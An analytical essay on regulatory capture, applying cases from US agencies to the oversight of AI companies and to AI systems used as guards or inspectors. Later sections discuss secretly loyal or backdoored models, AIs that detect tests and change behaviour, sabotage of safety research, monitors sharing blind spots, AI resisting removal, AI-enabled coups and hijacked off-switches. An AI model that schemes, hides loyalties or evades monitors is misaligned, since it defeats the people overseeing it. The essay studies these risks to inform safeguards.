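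Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that some decisions should depend on expertise and law, not on who is "owed a favor by those in office". Presidents already chose the FTC's chair and influenced its budget. If they can also dismiss its members at will, they can fire everyone from the other party and so evade the rule that no party may hold more than three of its five seats. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled. An industry that wins over one president could now change the policy of many agencies at once.

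The historical cases do not clearly favour either independent overseers or those under political control. The law protected the Civil Aeronautics Board's members from dismissal, yet the Board sheltered airlines from competition for decades, until presidents appointed reformers to run it. The Minerals Management Service and Japan's old nuclear regulator both sat inside government ministries, and the industries they regulated weakened them too. Protection from dismissal can help overseers resist politicians, but it does little for those who depend on a company for facts.

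The ruling's reach is still uncertain. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct history. Roberts also suggested that the rule might not cover a body that can only investigate. This could protect the NTSB, though Sotomayor listed a similar body, the Chemical Safety Board, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. *Judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that New York district judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's attempt that October to apply the same constitutional argument to ordinary civil servants. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that an appeals court was considering removals at two more boards in November.

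Congress can still protect commissions in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a large majority to approve any decision, so that the president's party could not act alone. Such rules would slow an agency down. They would also let a president stop it from acting by leaving seats empty, and an industry that dislikes regulation may want him to do so.

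### Independence and expertise

Safeguards that keep overseers away from an industry can also leave them knowing less about it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that dividing supervision of an industry among several regulators makes collusion harder, because no single regulator has enough information to sell. But Moss and Carpenter point out that McCarty's analysis of complex industries leads to the opposite advice. If the problem is that regulators understand too little, several small agencies may each depend on the industry more than one large agency would.

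Hiring rules involve the same trade-off. McCarty's regulator knows so little that he accepts the firm's proposal and misses his safety target by 10 units. He could instead hire engineers from the industry, whose advice leans 3 units towards the firm. With their help, he would set the limit himself with an error of 6 units in either direction. He would then miss by 9 or by 3, which averages 6 if both are equally likely. If hiring from the industry were banned, he would go back to accepting the firm's proposal and missing by 10. In this example, the ban is worthwhile only if the engineers are more biased than the firm.

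An agency can also train its own experts, which costs more and takes longer. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three American public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, had kept some independence from the industries they regulate, partly by building up their own scientific staff. The bureau that regulates gun dealers had much less independence. The comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise, because Congress has deliberately restricted the gun bureau, for example by generally limiting it to one routine inspection of each dealer a year.

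To guard against capture, Kwak recommends having boards of academics check an agency's methods and assigning officials to argue against the prevailing view. But Luigi Zingales warns in the same volume that industries can influence academic economists too.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant so that they get to know it well, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The commission loses some of that knowledge with each move, and the new inspector has to learn much of it from the company.

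## Are the bodies that oversee AI companies being captured?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can post inspectors inside a power plant because Congress gave it legal authority over reactors. Federal oversight of American AI companies is much weaker. It rests largely on a voluntary agreement with the White House, auditors the companies hire, the companies' own boards and a small government testing centre. Critics say the industry has captured, or soon will capture, much of this system. None of these arrangements yet meets Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture, often because there is no binding standard for an overseer to depart from.

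### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems.

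The accord is one page long. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", with roles for outside evaluators and independent directors. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law.

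The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

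The auditors have no deadline. As of early November, the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

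### Auditors whom the companies hire

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the work, since nobody has announced another source of funding. Pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under the same arrangement until researchers changed it, and the auditors' reports were often false.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. It could also limit the audit to minor risks, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

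Schellman sells AI audits, as Desai's article discloses, so it would probably gain from rules that require accredited auditors. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy they propose, but it does not make their description of the gaps wrong, and Wheeler reached a similar conclusion.

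Tirole's model of the dishonest supervisor suggests how strong the pressure on an AI auditor could be. Suppose a bad report would delay a new model by a month and cost its developer $500 million. Suppose also that the developer can reward the auditor's silence only through future contracts, so each dollar it spends is worth only one cent to the auditor. Silence could still be worth up to $5 million to the auditor, which could easily exceed the audit fee. These figures are invented, but an audit probably costs far less than a model release is worth.

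Defenders of the accord can fairly reply that some outside checking is better than none, and that companies can begin voluntary audits long before Congress agrees on a law. Audit methods are also improving. Desai describes a service, offered jointly by the professional body for American accountants and an AI certification company, that combines a conventional audit of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

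It is too early to call the auditors captured, because they have not yet produced reports that anyone could check against the facts. It is also unclear whether the companies weakened the accord. Their executives wanted voluntary commitments, but so did a president who has said he does not want to "stifle" the technology. The evidence so far suggests that the control is weak by design, but how much the industry shaped that design is unknown.

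A second tester could recheck a sample of the audits, as the engineers in Gujarat did. This may be easier for AI than for company accounts, since another team with access to the same model can repeat many of the tests. The government already has a body that could do the rechecking.

### The testing centre and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced AI models for safety and capability. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

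Two former government officials said that the White House had recently drawn CAISI closer, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. They said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

News of a more formal change had come out in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

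CAISI's leadership was already unstable. In April the administration dismissed a new director within days of hiring him. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has since run the centre on an acting basis. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Some critics fear that officials could now alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could get more attention and money by being closer to Trump.

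Political control is not in itself capture. The centre belongs to the executive branch, so the president is closer to being its designer than one of those it was built to restrain. Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* also applies, since voters can blame a president for a bad decision more easily than an official they have never heard of. If the president simply wants less testing, the centre has a weaker mandate, but the AI companies have not captured it.

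The centre would count as captured if the companies had used their influence at the White House to change what it tests or reports. They have plenty of opportunity to do so. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended the signing of the accord, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The Straits Times reports that other AI executives and investors were also among the committee's largest individual donors. However, no published account shows that a company asked for the new reporting arrangements or that anyone changed a finding. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

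The donations are a reason to investigate but do not prove capture. The end of publication is more worrying than the change in who reports to whom, because outsiders could compare published results with their own tests and with the companies' claims, whoever the centre's staff answered to.

### What happened to OpenAI's board

The accord also relies on independent committees of company directors. OpenAI's board once had more formal independence than most companies would accept, but when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned within a week and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

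OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business that could take money from investors, but it capped their returns and put the business under the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, not to the investors. They could also dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company in protest.

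The four directors had almost no support. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By 20 November it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

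Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In legal testimony in 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence had come from another executive, Mira Murati. The directors therefore had to judge the chief executive partly on what two of his subordinates chose to tell them.

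OpenAI's own account of Altman's dismissal rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed people involved and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board after the review.

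In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The change also removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

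OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control because it appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. Critics answer that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the directors have to supervise themselves.

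The evidence of intent is better in OpenAI's case than in most alleged cases of capture. Altman's supporters openly set out to reverse the board's dismissal of him and remove the directors behind it, and they succeeded within five days. But outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissal would have served OpenAI's mission, because the company has not published the evidence. Most of the staff believed it would do harm. The reversal was also a single event, and the Carpenter-Moss definition requires a repeated pattern. The new board may be captured, may agree with Altman on the merits, or may have learned that it cannot dismiss him.

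The directors had full legal power over the chief executive but could not use it once the staff and the largest investor had sided with him. Better information might have helped them explain themselves and win allies. A safety committee that can halt a release needs information even more, because it has to act before harm occurs. Basu cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee can respond to such warnings only if they reach it.

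### How much capture have researchers found?

Two studies have looked directly at capture in AI policy. The earlier one, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews from January and February 2024, so it is now mainly a record of what experts feared before most AI rules existed.

Most interviewees did not believe companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of 17 interviews. One described companies steering discussions towards technical details, where officials were bound to lose the argument, as a civilian would lose an argument with the military about its own statistics. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and companies withholding or selecting information came up in nine.

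Wei and colleagues also asked what AI regulation should achieve, and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement makes the first part of the three-part test hard to meet. Someone who thinks regulation should mainly protect privacy may see capture in a rule that someone who cares most about innovation would welcome.

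The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also showed the interviewees a table of possible mechanisms, which may have led some to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. The counts indicate what informed people worried about, but they do not measure how much any channel changed policy.

In the second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Their tone is more alarming than the first study's, and they urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But they state that the study does not try to measure how much capture occurs and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes.

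The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Researchers had collected 25 of them because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around major AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI law, between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second. The figure of 249 therefore cannot show how common these tactics are in news about AI, let alone in policymaking.

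Identifying a mechanism also took a good deal of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a recognised method, but another team might have settled them differently.

Many of the mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues list would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The list includes exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment, and disregarding existing laws, which was among those they found most often. A company that breaks copyright law has not thereby captured the courts or the copyright office. It might have captured a regulator that persistently declined to act, but showing that would require evidence about the regulator. The list is more useful as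 a guide to where to look for capture.

### Would licensing protect the public or the largest companies?

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs many AI start-ups, accused executives who wanted such rules of seeking a government-protected cartel.

History gives some support to Andreessen's argument. Licensing shielded established American airlines and trucking companies from new competitors for decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, regulators know less than companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would face pressure from other groups besides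 AI companies, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who might want it to protect their work from automation.

Only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study touched on companies using AI rules against competitors. One interviewee thought legal barriers hardly mattered because few newcomers could afford the billion dollars that training a leading model could cost. Another thought AI companies had no reason to seek such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That second reason is weaker now, because OpenAI had a great deal to protect by September 2026, when it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

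Others see the absence of strict rules as the sign of capture. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, a coalition of consumer, labour and civil society groups said that "Big Tech interests" had written it. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also expected capture to produce weak regulation or none. Carpenter and Moss would call capture of this kind corrosive.

Together, the two arguments risk making the charge impossible to refute, since strict rules would be taken as proof that large companies wanted protection and light rules as proof that they wanted freedom. Industry support does not settle the matter either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order on frontier AI that Trump signed in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but so did Mark Warner, a senior Democratic senator. Both sides also have their own interests, and Wei and colleagues cite both Altman and Andreessen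 as businesspeople whose warnings about capture seemed to serve them.

The details of a rule would be better evidence. A licence that any competent developer could obtain by passing published safety tests would do little to shut out competitors. A licence that required a newcomer to prove that the public needed another AI model, as the Civil Aeronautics Board required of airlines, would be much more suspicious. A voluntary rule is stronger evidence of corrosive capture if drafts show officials planned a binding one and dropped it at a company's request. Neither side has produced evidence of this kind for the accord.

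Some researchers would avoid having a single regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license several private regulators, from which AI companies would buy oversight. A government could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The paper acknowledges that private regulators might help companies cheat because they need customers. This system would still be stricter than the accord, under which no public body licenses the auditors.

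### Europe's stronger powers

The European Union has chosen binding law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

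| | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Who chooses the outside examiner | The company | The Commission, when it orders an evaluation |
| Deadline for the examiner's work | None announced | The Commission can set one |
| Penalty for refusing to cooperate | None | Fines |

The EU's arrangement also differs from the delegation to Boeing, because AI providers' staff do not sign approvals on the regulator's behalf. But providers still do most of the routine testing of their models, and the Commission has to rely on what they disclose to decide which models to examine more closely.

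Even a regulator with strong powers can be captured, since the industry can try to weaken the rules before anyone enforces them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the Commission in 2023 were with industry. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who acquired a stake in the AI company Mistral. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some of the law's requirements. Birhane and colleagues also point out that companies helped to draft the code of practice that helps providers comply with the law. They cite critics who say that successive versions weakened the code until its protections for human rights became optional.

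These are better grounds for suspicion than political donations, because they connect particular companies with particular provisions. Still, the companies did not get everything they wanted. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final law imposed binding duties.

Such large fines make the examiners' independence more important, because a provider facing a €1.2 billion penalty has much more to gain from a lenient evaluation than one that has signed a voluntary pledge. The Commission removes one source of pressure by choosing the examiners itself, but it cannot easily match the salaries that AI companies offer them. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, warns in a policy brief that regulators struggle to recruit specialists for this reason, and that borrowing staff from companies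 builds expertise but opens a revolving door between regulators and industry. The Commission could bar specialists from testing models made by companies they are likely to join, but so few companies build the most advanced models that it might then run short of testers.

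## Does this history apply to AI systems that act as guards or inspectors?

A regulator that cannot hire enough human testers could use AI systems for some of the testing, and AI companies already have AI systems check one another's work. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, leading models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. AI systems may therefore take over work that people did in the earlier cases, such as inspecting companies and guarding rulers. But those people wanted money, feared punishment and had families and careers, so it is unclear how much of the history applies to AI.

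### The Mamluk comparison

A half-joking essay of 2025, *al-Mamluk Takeover*, compares AI systems with the slave soldiers who took power in Egypt in 1250. It argues that the sultans faced an early version of what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make a capable system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. The comparison has five steps:

1. **Training for loyalty.** Rulers could not depend on tribal allies, so they bought foreign boys and spent 10 to 15 years training them to fight, govern and obey. Developers likewise train AI systems to be both capable and obedient.
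2. **Built-in limits.** A mamluk's sons were born free and so could not become mamluks, and his land returned to the state when he died. These rules were meant to stop any family from building up power.
3. **Growing dependence.** When Sultan al-Salih died during the French invasion, his widow and a eunuch hid his death and ran the state together with the mamluk commanders.
4. **Resistance to removal.** The new sultan, Turanshah, threatened to purge senior mamluks, and they killed him. The essay likens this to an AI system that seeks power because it expects its owners to shut it down.
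5. **Control over successors.** By the late thirteenth century, only mamluks could buy and train new mamluks. The equivalent would be AI systems that build their own successors without human control.

The essay concludes that initial loyalty does not guarantee lasting loyalty. In a footnote, it cautions against inferring that using AI agents is like owning slave soldiers.

The comparison is weakest where it treats the coup as a failure of training. Al-Salih's mamluks fought for him as he had hoped, but they did not transfer that loyalty to his son. If the analogy holds, developers should worry about systems that faithfully serve one person, as well as about systems that disobey. The essay's claim that al-Salih's dynasty took no precautions also contradicts its own account of the limits on land and inheritance.

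The essay notes that Cairo flourished under the Mamluks and raises the possibility that a failure of alignment could turn out as well. One reader objected that the Mamluks had practical reasons to want a strong and prosperous Egypt, whereas AI systems that could do all human work would look after people only if they cared about them. Another noted that sultans needed many mamluks because each soldier could do only a limited amount, and asked whether powerful AI would be one large model or many smaller ones.

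The Mamluk coup is also a single case, chosen because it fits the essay's argument. The Praetorian Guard, by contrast, mostly stayed loyal for about a century. The coup illustrates a danger that AI researchers had already described, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how likely that danger is.

### Could AI help a few people seize power?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses more on obedient AI systems than on rebellious ones. It considers future systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

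Its argument starts with the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall or talk to journalists, and workers can strike. A ruler or plotter who could replace these people with AI would no longer need their consent. This could happen in three ways, which might reinforce one another. A leader could openly insist that AI systems obey him personally. A company executive could have AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself.

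History suggests that rulers depend on human cooperation. Mahmud II spent 18 years winning over gunners and religious scholars before he attacked the Janissaries, and with an army of obedient machines he might not have needed them. In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 46), Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. But human cooperation does not always protect oversight. OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving to pressure the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive.

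Plotters also need less active help than the argument may suggest. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station and announce they have already won. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Programming military AI to stay out of politics would not be enough to prevent such a coup.

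Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson said about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up".

### Forethought's safeguards and their critics

Forethought matches its main safeguards to the ways in which someone might gain control of military AI:

| Route to a coup | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| One leader commands the whole force | Divide command among several officials, and train systems to refuse illegal orders |
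| A developer plants a secret loyalty | Buy from several independent developers, and give auditors access to the models and their training data |
| Someone hacks the systems | Use the strongest AI to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them |
| Someone secretly builds a private force | Put AI weapons research under the oversight of several government bodies |

Forethought also wants companies to share their most capable systems with a range of outsiders, and governments to avoid merging AI development into one national project unless other risks require it. It admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but replies that removing some of them requires another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The first point is doubtful, because President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving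 Congress the notice that the law required.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, questioned the rule that AI systems should always follow the law. The United States exists because American colonists broke British law, and people in an authoritarian country may have good reason to break away illegally. An army that never disobeyed the law could make such changes impossible. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might prevent too much change. He suggested that in a constitutional crisis AI systems might instead weigh everyone's interests and try to act wisely. That would give them a great deal of discretion, which rulers have usually tried to deny their guards.

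Another dispute is whether preventing human coups could make an AI takeover more likely. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a summary the researchers posted online, one reader supposed that a takeover by a person would be a tenth as bad as one by AI. On that assumption, the reader argued, preventing a human coup could do harm if the coup would have ended the reckless competition that makes an AI takeover likely. One of the researchers replied that someone staging such a coup would have to trust AI systems without other people to check them, which would make it easy for disloyal systems to take power. He agreed that anyone who considers an AI takeover that much worse should examine how each safeguard affects both risks. Independent audits probably reduce both risks.

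A third reader suggested, cynically by his own account, that leaders would use the threat of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. In a separate discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader complained that preventing a coup in the leading country would do nothing for people elsewhere. The cynical objection has more historical support. Septimius Severus, for example, dismissed the Guard after it had murdered an emperor, then refilled it with his own soldiers.

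### Many copies, one flaw

A developer can copy an AI system as often as it likes, and each copy will behave in much the same way. A force of guards or inspectors made up of these copies is therefore as dependable as the original and shares any flaw it has.

Suppose a ruler has ten guards, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that six or more are disloyal is about 1 in 6,800. If the guards are ten copies of one AI system, either all are loyal or none is, and the chance is 1 in 10. If the guards are instead copies of two systems from different developers, and those systems fail independently, the chance that all the guards are disloyal falls to 1 in 100.

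Roman emperors similarly kept a separate force of German bodyguards. Galba disbanded it, and the Praetorians overthrew him within months, though one case proves little. Juniper's encryption devices are better evidence against depending on a single supplier, because whoever replaced one number in their shared software could then read traffic from any device running it.

Using two suppliers helps only if their systems fail for different reasons. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that secret loyalties will be unrelated across companies, so one company's AI could check another's. This is plausible for loyalties planted on purpose, since rival executives would each want systems loyal to themselves, but less plausible for accidental flaws, because companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff.

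### Testing and retraining

The biggest advantage that designers of AI guards have over earlier rulers is that they can put a system through thousands of simulated crises, change it and try again. A sultan could not repeatedly stage false successions to see how his guards would behave. The advantage depends on who does the testing and how much they can see.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into publicly available models, and that auditors who can only question a model may miss them. It also mentions a model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked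 several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded.

Banerjee is more optimistic. He points out that few people are in a position to plant a loyalty, so auditors have a short list of suspects. An auditor looking for an accidental flaw has no such list. Banerjee adds that auditors need to catch a given person's scheme only once.

The Gujarat experiment supports independent and unannounced testing of AI systems. But unlike chimneys, AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The history of inspection gives little guidance on that problem.

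The historical cases contain nothing comparable to retraining, so designers will have to learn about it from experiments on AI systems. Turanshah might have survived if he could have made his father's soldiers loyal to him. But retraining can also hide a problem, because a model penalised for writing about a shortcut may learn to take it without mentioning it.

### Guards and inspectors without wages

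An AI inspector needs no wages, has no relatives who need jobs, and has no future career in the industry, so most of the side payments in Tirole's model would be worthless to it.

A company would gain just as much from a lenient report if the inspector were an AI system instead of a person. It would not have to bribe the inspector if it could choose a lenient one or adjust the one it had. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations at plants that could neither choose nor pay them. This finding applies well to AI inspectors because it concerns the incentives of whoever appoints the inspector. An AI company should not have the final say over which AI system inspects it or how that system is set up.

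Lessons about paying guards apply poorly to AI systems. McMahon and Slantchev's model assumes that a general values his position and fears death or prison. Nobody knows whether any equivalent would influence an AI system, particularly one that exists in thousands of copies. A comment on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* questions whether "loyalty" is a useful word for language models, because they lack the continuity of a human life. The word can still describe whose interests a system's behaviour serves, but it should not suggest that gratitude or a pay rise would keep the system faithful.

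### Dependence on AI for information

People who supervise AI increasingly learn what it has done from other AI systems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research collected the companies' own figures for AI agents that do research and programming. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity at Anthropic and OpenAI.

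The volume of work makes this hard to avoid. Based on the figures, there are at least 50 million records a week at Anthropic alone. Agents are also taking on more responsibility. AI led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising and approving the results.

Published tests of whether AI systems deliberately undermine oversight are fairly encouraging. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested versions of Anthropic's Claude models before their release and found that two did not sabotage safety research unprompted, though they may have detected that they were being tested. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put the company's Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in 2 to 3 per cent of runs, in many cases by going too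 far to finish a task or play a role. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, because the researchers chose situations that invited sabotage.

These tests do not measure how much an honest AI inspector misses. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the systems they watch. The NSA misled the US surveillance court for years, apparently in large part because nobody there fully understood the agency's own system. A company that relies on AI to explain what other AI is doing could be similarly misled, even if no system tries to deceive it.

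The historical evidence is strongest on how overseers get their information. American oil regulators, the FAA, Japan's nuclear regulators and the surveillance court all depended on the bodies they oversaw for vital facts, and all learned of serious problems late. The Senate committee that investigated the CIA did better because it obtained original documents. Overseers of AI should therefore have their own access to records of what AI systems did, not just summaries.

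Access to original records will not help much if nobody has time to read them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how many planted faults get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. Apollo has tested monitoring systems made by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might gain from more demand for such tests. However, the Gujarat re-checks are independent evidence that the general approach can work.

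### Overrides and off-switches

Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a human-controlled remote off-switch that works even if the AI malfunctions. This switch could stop a coup, but it would also be useful to anyone planning one.

Intruders took over built-in functions in Athens and at Juniper, and they might do the same with off-switches. An off-switch is less dangerous than a wiretap in one respect, because a thief could stop the weapons but not aim them. But stopping them might be enough. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, a president hacks into his country's military AI, disables some of it and uses the rest to impose martial law. Stolen off-switches would give him a way to do the disabling.

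A rule can serve as an override too. If military AI always obeys the courts, whoever controls the courts controls the army. Davidson suggested that AI systems could act on their prediction of how Supreme Court justices would rule if they were acting in good faith. Without that condition, justices who wanted a coup could authorise one.

The wiretapping cases are strong enough evidence to influence how engineers build an override, but they cannot settle whether a particular weapon should have one. No official or supplier should be able to use an override alone, and a separate system that the user cannot alter should record every use. Davidson also proposes dividing control between companies, so that one company's AI operates a military robot and another's can shut it down. A plotter would then have to subvert both companies' systems to be sure of keeping the robot running.
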